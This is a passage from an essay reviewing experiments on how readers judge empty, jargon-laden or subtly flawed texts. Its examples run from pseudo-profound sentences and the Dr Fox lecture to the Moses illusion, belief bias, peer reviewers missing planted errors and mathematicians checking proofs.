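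The basic effect has replicated fairly well. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, ran four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings, more than irrelevant material from the social sciences or from prestigious "hard" sciences did. Because it raised them for good and circular explanations alike, it seems to lower readers' threshold for approval more than it weakens their ability to tell the two apart. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy*, combined 60 experiments and found a modest effect overall. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or had mock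 jurors reach a verdict.

Pictures and charts have been less persuasive. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a brain image made a scientific argument seem sounder. Michael and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that the image had almost no effect. Tal and Wansink claimed in 2016 that a trivial graph made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried four times to reproduce that result and could not. Looking scientific is therefore not always enough to persuade readers. Neuroscience may have an advantage because people already think the brain is the right place to look for explanations of behaviour.

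Eriksson also mentions the broader explanation that people are impressed by what they don't understand, which Sperber has called the guru effect. Oppenheimer's students weren't impressed, but they had no particular reason to think an anonymous applicant's essay was worth the effort. A reader who trusts the source may instead take difficulty as a sign of depth.

### Sentences assembled at random

Researchers added the equation and the brain scans to texts that already had some content. They have also used texts with no content, which they usually describe with a term from philosophy.

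In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it serves his purpose. On this definition, bullshit can be true and make perfect sense. A politician who praises the nation's founders to seem patriotic could be right about every one of them. His praise would still be bullshit because of his attitude to the truth, which a reader can't see on the page.

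Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, start from Frankfurt but study the narrower case of sentences that seem to have a deep meaning but don't. They took these from two websites that combine fashionable words at random into grammatical sentences. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, an author of books on spirituality and health. A typical sentence is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena."

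Frankfurt's definition concerns where a statement comes from, and this one also concerns what a reader can get out of it. Applying Frankfurt's definition to a chatbot requires deciding whether a program can be indifferent to the truth, or whether only its makers and users can. Emptiness is easier to study because it is a property of the text, whoever or whatever produced it. The invented advice about mentors, with its "holistic approach that puts people first", would be just as empty if its author had meant every word.

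In the first experiment, 280 undergraduates rated ten such sentences on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all profound |
| 2 | Somewhat profound |
| 3 | Fairly profound |
| 4 | Definitely profound |
| 5 | Very profound |

The average rating was about 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and roughly a quarter of the students averaged more than 3. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking tended to give lower ratings.

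This average is hard to interpret. Four of the five options describe the sentence as at least somewhat profound, so a participant who is unsure or being polite will probably choose one of them. The experiment also had no meaningful sentences to compare with the random ones, which is another form of the missing false alarm rate problem. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a participant who averages 3 is unable to recognise nonsense or just uses the word "profound" generously.

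Pennycook and colleagues dealt with the second problem in later experiments by adding motivational sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". This let them measure each person's sensitivity by subtracting their rating of the nonsense from their rating of the sayings. Analytical thinkers gave the nonsense lower ratings but did not mark down the sayings in the same way, so they were not just harsher judges. The measure is rough, though, since some motivational sayings are not very profound either.

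Craig Dalton raised a more basic objection in a 2016 commentary, *Bullshit for You; Transcendence for Me*. A reader may find unintended meaning in a random sentence, much as people do in an abstract painting, and the experience may be worthwhile. This objection is fair for private reflection but much less so for a business report, whose reader wants to know what the author found.

Shane Littrell (2026), in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, applied the method to management jargon. He mixed computer-generated sentences in this jargon with real quotations from company leaders and asked more than 1,000 office workers to rate the business savvy of each statement. Workers who rated the generated sentences highly tended to score lower on analytical thinking, do worse on a test of workplace decisions, and see their own supervisors as more charismatic. These correlations don't show that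 jargon causes bad decisions.

A high rating for profundity or savvy also doesn't show that a reader believes the sentence. It is hard to say what believing that wholeness quiets infinite phenomena would involve, or what anyone who believed it would do differently. Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Who Falls for Fake News?*, found that people who rate such sentences as profound also tend to rate false headlines as accurate. This helps show which people are easily impressed, but not how likely an empty report is to change anyone's mind.

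### The Dr Fox lecture

Most of these experiments used a sentence or a short paragraph. Someone reading a whole report has more text to judge, and more chances to notice that it isn't developing an argument. The best-known demonstration with longer material used a lecture.

For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play Dr Myron L. Fox, a fictitious authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The actor knew nothing about the subject. Using a popular article on game theory, they coached him to fill an hour with double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, delivered with warmth and humour. Eleven educators in psychiatry, psychology and social work heard him in person, and another 44 professionals watched a recording. Most of their answers to a short questionnaire were favourable, and one person claimed to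 have read Dr Fox's publications.

The experiment with the actor is weak because it had no comparison lecture. Nobody heard the same actor give a sound talk, or a dull speaker give the same nonsense. The audience may have been responding to the jokes or the impressive introduction, or just being polite to a visitor. The physicist Alan Sokal's hoax, which Eriksson cites, has a similar limitation. In 1996 the journal *Social Text* published a paper that Sokal had deliberately made nonsensical. This shows that such a paper can be published, but not how often that happens or whether the editors could usually tell nonsense from sense.

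Ware and Reed Williams made the missing comparisons in *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1975). They recorded the actor giving a lecture with 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, each in a lively and a flat version. Each of 207 students watched one of the six recordings, rated it and took a test. When the delivery was lively, students rated the lecture with the least content about as highly as the one with the most, but their test scores depended on the amount of content. Lively delivery also raised the scores.

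*Educational Seduction* (Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, 1982) reviewed the experiments that followed. Delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small effect on learning, and the reverse was true of content. A lecturer's ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much the students learned. In a reanalysis the same year, Marsh and Ware found that content affected ratings more when students had an incentive to learn the material. This fits Sperber and colleagues' view that people pay closer attention when something is at stake.

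In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed students the original recording. These students enjoyed the lecture too, but when asked whether they had learned anything from it, they tended to say they had not.

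## Experiments with errors planted in ordinary prose

The experiments with rhymes, equations and random sentences measured how much readers believed or admired a text. To measure whether readers notice a flaw, researchers plant an error at a known place in a text and count how many readers find it. The texts range from a single question to a full medical paper.

### One wrong word

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although in the Bible the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that participants answered 52.3% of the four questions of this kind as if nothing were wrong with them, even though the researchers had warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The participants knew the right names, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. The Conversation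 reports 80% for the original study, probably because it counts only the question about Moses.

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested whether people notice the wrong name but answer anyway because they can tell what the question means. They told some participants to ignore such slips and others to flag them. If people notice a slip and then forgive it, ignoring slips takes an extra step and should be harder than flagging them. But the participants who ignored slips answered faster and made fewer errors.

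To make errors easy to flag, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 online workers 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong detail, and always included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". The workers chose it for 32% of the distorted questions and 2% of the sound ones. They fell for 53% of the distorted questions. The rate was about the same when the researchers counted only questions for which the worker later supplied the right detail.

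Financial incentives made little difference. In another of their experiments, students who gained or lost 30 cents per question fell for an average of 8.1 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake. The incentives did not reliably increase the number of correct answers.

A wrong word is more likely to escape notice if it suits its surroundings. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, and when Erickson and Mattson replaced him with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulated two decades of such experiments. In one of them, Barton and Sanford asked where to bury the survivors of a crash. In one version of the question, 80% of people noticed the problem when the crash involved a bicycle, but only 26% when it involved a plane. Plane crashes bring burials to mind, so the question sounds sensible.

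Attention also matters. In a study by Kamas and colleagues, people caught 62% of distorted questions when that was their only task, and 40% when they also had to answer the questions. People reading a report are usually in the second situation, because they aren't reading only to find errors. But Büttner's notes suggest that at least some of the difference arose because people with only one task were more willing to object, not because they were better at detecting distortions.

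Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that people were less likely to miss errors in their own field. But most people who fall for the Moses question already know the ark was Noah's, so experts' advantage may come more from a habit of using their knowledge while they read than from the knowledge itself.

Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite a 2008 study in which Song and Schwarz found that people fell for the illusion less often when the question was harder to process. This is unusually direct evidence that ease of reading can make people miss an error. The results with coloured print were mixed, however, so it would be good to repeat the study on a large scale.

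Missing the wrong name does little harm at the time. Anyone who says "two" has answered the question the asker presumably meant, and reading for the gist saves effort. But it can do harm later, as Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, where errors people had overlooked later affected their memory. Still, a wrong name that leaves the answer unchanged is quite different from a flaw that breaks an argument.

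### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) planted errors that damaged the meaning of a text. They gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, inflation and politics in the media. The students knew that the texts could contain contradictions, and had to write down the numbers of any sentences that contradicted each other and explain why. They had also worked through a practice text in which an experimenter pointed out two contradictions.

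In the text on politics, one sentence describes "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference" among voters, but the next explains "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". These two sentences always came last. Some students read only the paragraph that contained them, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. The researchers also varied the wording of the final sentence. "This stability" implies that the reader has already been told about the stability, while the alternative, "thus stabilizing political opinions", presents it as new information.

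| Text | How the last sentence introduced the clash | Students who found it | Students who missed it but felt they understood the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As something already mentioned | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new information | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As something already mentioned | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new information | 38% | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues' explanation is that readers who see "this" look back for the stability and find the opposite. When the stability is presented as new information, readers have no reason to look back, so they add it to what they know. The introductory paragraphs contained no planted errors, but they gave readers more ideas that the last sentence might connect to.

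The longer texts did not make students more cautious about reporting contradictions. Each student also read one text without a contradiction, and students wrongly reported one in its last two sentences 15% of the time in the short version and 19% in the long version. Combining these rates with the detection rates gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 for one paragraph and 0.9 for three, so adding two harmless paragraphs roughly halved it.

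Students could barely tell from their sense of understanding that they had missed a contradiction. In the three-paragraph texts, those who missed it rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4 in 76% of cases, compared with 83% for those who found it. Finding the contradiction may justify a high rating, but the students who missed it had no such justification. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they are following a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar word. This resembles Levine's truth-default theory, in which people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious.

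All these contradictions were between adjacent sentences. In two earlier, unpublished studies, the researchers had used a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted an unstated implication of earlier parts. In the first study, 92% of readers were fairly or very certain that they understood the late passage, as were 95% in the second. In interviews, nobody in the second group reported having noticed the contradiction.

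The distance between the clashing ideas may not be the only reason these readers missed the contradictions. They also had to infer one of the ideas, and they weren't told to look for contradictions. *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, a set of studies with schoolchildren, provides separate evidence that leaving an idea unstated matters. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones. Even 12-year-olds judged many inconsistent essays comprehensible, although they remembered the information and could draw the inferences.

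### Believable conclusions and other people's arguments

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements. To find a flaw in an argument, they have to ask whether the conclusion follows, and readers who already believe the conclusion may not ask. Evans, Barston and Pollard studied this belief bias in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). In the first of three experiments, they placed each argument in a passage of about 80 words that resembled a news article. They told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true, then asked whether a conclusion followed.

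Two of the arguments share the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? |
|---|---|---|
| Some cigarettes are not addictive | Yes: the inexpensive ones can't be addictive | No |
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No: every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette | Yes |

The next table shows how often participants accepted each kind of argument in the three experiments.

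| Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

The famous 92% for invalid arguments comes from the first and smallest experiment, and the other two found about two thirds. In those two, participants could partly tell valid from invalid arguments even when the conclusions were believable (d′ of about 0.7 and 0.9, against zero in the first experiment), though they did better when the conclusions were unbelievable (1.4 and 1.6). This brings the 1983 results closer to the later finding by Trippas and colleagues that belief hardly changes sensitivity.

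Removing the surrounding prose did not help readers find the flaw. One group in the second experiment saw only the premises and the conclusion and accepted the invalid but believable argument as often (63%) as the comparable group that read it in a passage.

Evans and colleagues also recorded many of the participants explaining their answers. In the second experiment, 29 of those recorded accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of the 29 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. Those who rejected the argument seem to have paid more attention to its conclusion than to its premises, though people can make up explanations of their answers afterwards.

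In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations of why logic affects people's judgments less when the conclusion is believable. In the first, people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, so a reader needs a reason to start checking. In the second, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow and accept one that is merely consistent with the premises, so a reader could check carefully and still approve the argument about mentors.

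*Necessity, possibility and belief* also compares believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones. People had a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions and were somewhat more willing to accept believable ones. A reader with no opinion on the subject may therefore miss the flaw too. None of these experiments tested whether people wanted a conclusion to be true, which is different from finding it believable.

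People nearly always agree with the conclusions of their own arguments, so we would expect them to judge those arguments leniently too. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking 237 people online to solve five short logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answers. For one problem, the answer and reason were really the participant's own, and the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer.

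Just under half of the participants (47%) did not notice the switch. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they were not simply dismissing whatever a stranger said. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures (69% and 43%). In that experiment, participants had first given quick answers, then written reasons for them and had a chance to change their minds. Writing reasons did little to expose mistakes, as participants changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

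There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The researchers excluded everyone who said they had noticed the switch, and those people had solved the problem correctly more often. Discover points out that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. The switch also changed two things at once, making the argument seem to come from a stranger and oppose the answer participants thought they had given. Trouche and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to disagreement. If they are right, readers are as lenient with a stranger's argument as with their own when they already agree with its conclusion.

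### Medical papers with planted errors

Referees for scientific journals ought to be better at finding planted errors than students and online workers, because they know the subject and an editor has asked them to criticise the paper.

In a 1998 study by Baxt and colleagues, an emergency medicine journal sent its reviewers a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The same year, Godlee and colleagues reported inserting eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. Reviewers found two on average, and nobody found more than five.

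In the largest study of this kind, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Individual reviewers differed a lot, with *Keep calm and carry on* reporting a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

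Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but all of them can still miss the same error. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). They would all miss it more often if the error was hard for everyone to find.

The reviewers were best at finding biased randomisation, an unfair way of deciding which patients get which treatment. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular against relying on reviewers to catch errors about the context of the study. Most of Baxt's reviewers also missed the unsupported conclusion. These findings suggest that experts are best at finding faults they have learned to look for in a particular place. A reviewer can check randomisation in the methods section, but has to compare a conclusion with results from elsewhere in the paper and may need to know other research to check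 the context.

Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error presumably leads to rejection, but reviewers who had already decided to reject may also have looked harder for reasons.

Reviewers may also notice more than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed the *BMJ* paper with eight errors without knowing they were planted. She later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to send a fuller list, which the editors never requested. The study counted her as missing most of the errors, even though her review gave the journal what it needed. Her objection applies less well to reviewers who recommended publication, since they had no reason to leave out serious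 errors they had noticed.

These studies also had no sound papers for comparison, so their false alarm rate is unknown. The experiments with Moses questions, contradictions and syllogisms are stronger on this point, but their texts are much less like what people read at work.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Authors who make a mistake usually write the rest of the paper to fit it, whereas a researcher inserts a planted error into text written around the correct version. Texts with planted errors also contain more errors than usual, and Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch errors better when there are more of them. A reviewer has more chances to become suspicious of a paper with 14 errors than of a paper with one.

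The limited evidence on faults that were not planted is no more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. However, a missing detail is not quite the same as an error, and a reviewer may think it too minor to mention.

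## How students and mathematicians check a proof

The referees of medical papers sometimes needed to know other research to find an error. Checking a mathematical proof should be easier, because a proof is supposed to contain everything the reader needs to check it, apart from definitions and established theorems. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, use the term "proof validation" for reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct. When people read a proof to understand it instead, they usually assume it is correct because it comes from a teacher or a textbook.

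Proofs leave out some steps because a complete one would be far too long to read, so readers have to supply many of the warrants that justify the steps. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), building on work by Weber and Alcock, divides this into three tasks: noticing that a step needs a warrant, inferring the warrant, and judging whether it holds.

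In the proof that 2 = 1, a reader who sees the division by a − b as mere tidying up may not notice that the step needs a warrant, a rule that justifies it. A reader who does notice has to infer that rule, including the condition that the divisor is not zero, and then check whether a − b is zero. It is, because the proof states four lines earlier that a = b. The Math Doctors' correspondent named the rule without its condition, and so had nothing to check.

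It also helps to understand why division by zero is impossible, and many students don't. *Undefined*, a poster by Lafrance, Sprague and Braithwaite, reports preliminary results from 46 undergraduates at Florida State University. The students were less accurate and less confident on simple arithmetic when the divisor was zero, although three quarters were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They also rated arguments for true and false statements about division. In one argument for the false statement that 3 ÷ 0 = 0, division is the opposite of multiplication, so if 3 ÷ 0 = x, then 3x = 0 and x must be 0. The correct equation is 0 × x = 3, which no number satisfies. Another argument uses the example of sharing no flowers among three vases, which is 0 ÷ 3 rather than 3 ÷ 0. On average, the students found concrete arguments like the one about the vases more convincing than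 formal ones.

But these students could see the zero. Neither this study nor the main experiments on proof validation included a proof with a hidden division by zero, so they can't show how often readers miss one.

### Four arguments about multiples of three

Selden and Selden used the theorem that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. They took four purported proofs from a take-home test given to earlier students.

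| Argument | How it goes | Is it a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats odd and even values of n² separately, and writes n² = (3n + 1)² in one case and n² = (3n)² in the other | No, it contains many errors |
| 2 | Supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and works out that n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3 | Yes, though it could be clearer |
| 3 | Writes n² as 3x, so that n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n | No, nothing supports the last step |
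| 4 | Supposes that n² is a multiple of 3, immediately writes n = 3m, and works out that n² = 3(3m²) | No, it assumes what it should prove |

Argument 4 actually proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². Because the theorem is true, readers can't tell from the conclusion that the argument is wrong, whereas they could if the conclusion were "2 = 1".

The readers were eight American undergraduates, the whole class of an introductory proof course. Their instructor interviewed each of them for about an hour. The students first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then judged the four arguments one at a time while thinking aloud, and finally looked at all four again.

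At first, 15 of the students' 32 judgments were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as no better than chance, which is a little harsh because it counts every "unsure" as a failure. If the students had guessed in those nine cases, they would have been right about 61% of the time overall. They rejected flawed arguments in 10 of 24 judgments (42%). Nobody rejected the sound argument, though three students were unsure about it. With only one sound argument and eight readers, this is weak evidence of skill, but it suggests that the students' main problem was accepting bad arguments.

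By the end, 26 of the 32 judgments were right, and the detection rate had risen to 75%, still without false alarms. Rereading may not be the only cause, because the interviewer had also been asking questions and explaining conventions, though she never said which arguments were proofs. Selden and Selden attribute most of the improvement to these conversations. The students had also been able to compare the arguments. For their last judgment they could no longer answer "unsure", but this can't explain much of the gain, because only two "unsure" answers remained by then. To find out how much rereading helps on its own, the researchers would have needed a second group who reread the arguments without an interviewer.

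One student, KC, first said she thought argument 4 was a proof. When the interviewer asked her to explain parts of it, she tried rewriting one of the expressions, fell silent for 30 seconds, and then said it was not a proof because it had shown that m was a multiple of 3 but not that n was. She was right to reject it and partly right about why. The argument does end with a claim about m, but its more serious fault is that it starts from n = 3m.

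Most of the errors the students noticed were small mistakes in notation or calculation. Only the two who had proved the theorem themselves saw that argument 4 established the converse instead of the theorem. Another student still accepted the argument at the end, and wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". She may well have understood every line, because most of the algebra is correct. Processing fluency theory predicts this sort of mistake, although one student's comment is not enough evidence that she accepted the argument because it was easy to follow.

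The students told Selden and Selden that they read proofs carefully, for example by taking each step slowly and checking that it followed from the last. Their first judgments suggest that they could not yet do this reliably.

Other readers of proofs have also been misled by form. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes a study by Martin and Harel in which people training to teach in elementary schools would accept flawed arguments in the two-column layout of school geometry and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock cite a similar finding by Healy and Hoyles, whose school students expected teachers to give algebraic arguments the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. The students may not have judged the arguments that way themselves.

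Weber also mentions a study in which he and Alcock gave 13 undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason. A researcher who recorded only the verdicts would have overestimated how many students found the flaw.

### How mathematicians settle a doubtful step

Weber gave Selden and Selden's four arguments to eight mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States, none of whom specialised in number theory. He then gave them up to four harder arguments to read as if someone had submitted them to an expository journal. The mathematicians thought aloud as they read. All eight rejected arguments 1 and 4, and seven accepted argument 2.

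Before checking each argument line by line, seven of the eight worked out its overall structure, for example whether it was a direct proof or a proof by contradiction, and whether its assumptions suited that structure. One rejected argument 4 on reaching its second line, because it assumed the conclusion. Someone who checks only the calculations can easily miss this fault, because it lies in the starting assumption.

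The mathematicians read 225 statements that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They had doubts about the other 77 but then accepted them, and Weber classified their reasons:

| What settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| A short proof of the statement | 15 |
| An informal argument, without the details | 33 |
| One or more examples | 19 |
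| Something else | 10 |

It is surprising that some mathematicians relied on examples, because mathematicians teach students that examples don't prove a general statement. One of the harder arguments relies on the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician proved this by squaring a general odd number: (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got the remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and was satisfied. In a third case, a mathematician accepted a claim about 3 raised to any even power after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10.

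These claims were all true, and the mathematicians did not choose their examples at random. In seven of the 19 cases, working through an example showed them why the statement had to hold for every other number. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn an example into a proof without bothering to do so, or may have wanted only high confidence. A later paper, *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014), argues that it is too simple to say that mathematicians become certain through deduction and not through examples or authority.

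Inglis and Alcock point out that readers can also fill a gap with a warrant the author never had in mind. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the step is true, but a knowledgeable reader may repair an argument without noticing that it needed repair.

### A false line about prime numbers

Weber wrote one of his harder arguments himself, as a decoy with a hidden flaw. It sets out to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. This is true, but the argument doesn't prove it. It goes roughly as follows:

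1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together and add 4 to get a new number, a.
3. Then a also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
4. Every number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is divisible by a prime that does so too.
5. But no prime on the list divides a, because it divides the product and doesn't divide 4.
6. This is a contradiction, so the list can't be complete.

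Step 4 is false. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors are 3 and 7, which both leave remainder 3. The same thing happens whenever two numbers with remainder 3 are multiplied:

(4j + 3)(4k + 3) = 4(4jk + 3j + 3k + 2) + 1

A short list shows how this breaks the argument. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, which is 3 × 3. If the list were 5 and 13, a would be 65 + 4 = 69, which is 3 × 23. Neither 9 nor 69 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so there is no contradiction.

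The false step is tempting partly because it closely resembles a true statement. Every number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3, since a product of numbers with remainder 1 always leaves remainder 1. A standard proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 uses this fact, and a reader who half remembers it may find step 4 familiar.

Testing examples would not reliably catch this error. Of the 12 numbers from 5 to 49 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, only 9, 21, 33 and 49 contradict step 4. A reader who tested one of the 12 at random would have a two in three chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who tested three would have about a one in four chance. Even so, all eight of Weber's mathematicians rejected the argument.

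### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock compared experts and beginners directly, which neither earlier study had done. They recruited 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians from Loughborough University in England. Each participant judged six arguments on a screen, alone and at their own pace, while hidden cameras recorded their eye movements. This avoids a weakness of the interviews, where talking aloud may have changed how people read.

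Arguments 1 to 4 were about multiples of three, and argument 6 was about prime numbers. Argument 5 was a new derivation of the rule that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating a power of x fails for 1/x because it divides by zero, so the argument considers powers that approach −1. The next table shows how many readers accepted each argument, with Weber's results for comparison.

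| Argument | Main fault | Weber's mathematicians (of 8) | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians (of 12) | Inglis and Alcock's students (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many errors | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | None, but awkwardly written | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | An unexplained step | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Disputed | Not used | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | One false line | 0 | 0 | 8 |

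Arguments 1, 4 and 6 are clearly flawed. Across the two studies, mathematicians judged them 60 times and never accepted one. The students rejected them only 48% of the time. They also rejected argument 2, which Selden and Selden regard as sound, 39% of the time, so their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.2. Inglis and Alcock did not ask readers to point to the error, so some of the students' correct rejections may have been guesses.

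The mathematicians rejected argument 2 about as often as the students did (5 of 12). So they were much better at finding clear flaws, but no more likely to accept a sound argument that was badly written.

The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, and the mathematicians spent longer on the words. Most of the logic of a proof is in its words, such as "suppose" and "therefore", so Inglis and Alcock think the students may have neglected the logic. The students also rested their eyes on the formulae for longer at a time (433 milliseconds against 343), which suggests that they may have found the symbols harder to take in as well.

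The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than the students did, 78.8 times per argument compared with 53.3. Nearly all the difference came from moves between consecutive lines, as one would expect if the mathematicians were looking for the warrant that connects each line to the one before.

To test this explanation, Inglis and Alcock looked more closely at argument 6. They judged that six of its eight transitions from one line to the next needed a warrant. They counted how often each reader looked at a line, went back to the line before, and returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 times more for transitions that needed a warrant than for those that did not, and the students 5.0 times more.

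These figures seem to be totals. More transitions needed a warrant than did not, so some difference would appear even if readers looked back equally often at every transition, and it would be bigger for people who looked back more often in general. The mathematicians' other eye movements suggest that they looked back about 50% more often than the students, which alone would make their difference about one and a half times the students'. It was actually three times as large. The result therefore supports the explanation, although it comes from one argument and was only just statistically significant.

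A reader who looked back only one line would not find the flaw in the proof that 2 = 1. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that their measure leaves out warrants that depend on more distant lines.

Eye movements also cast doubt on what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants said that they skimmed a proof for the general idea before checking the details. If the Loughborough mathematicians had done this, they would have looked at the last line early. On average, they first looked at it after 50% of their reading time, and the students after 66%. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not show this. The averages could hide a few people who did skim, and readers had little reason to skim such short arguments, though they might behave differently with a 40-page paper.

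This is consistent with Weber's observation that mathematicians check a proof's structure first. They can often tell from the opening lines what kind of proof they are reading.

### Missed errors or different standards

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians agree to a remarkable degree about which arguments are proofs. The splits over arguments 2, 3 and 5 (7–5, 5–7 and 6–6) fit that claim poorly. The mathematicians who accepted an argument may have missed an error that the others saw, which would mean that even experts are unreliable on short proofs. Or they may all have seen the same thing and disagreed about whether it mattered.

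There is good evidence that Weber's eight mathematicians disagreed about whether the gap in argument 3 mattered. The argument goes from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n, with no reason given. All eight knew a theorem that fills this gap: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. But they did not know whether the student who wrote the argument was entitled to use it. Five judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said it depended on what the class had already proved.

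The students at Loughborough rejected argument 3 more often than the mathematicians did (14 of 18 against 7 of 12), though chance could explain the difference. Perhaps the step looked worse to students who couldn't think of a reason for it. If so, expertise can make a reader more lenient towards a missing premise.

The objections to argument 5 were also partly about standards. One mathematician could not tell which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function the author was using, but thought the argument would probably work. Another thought it was probably valid but had too many hidden assumptions.

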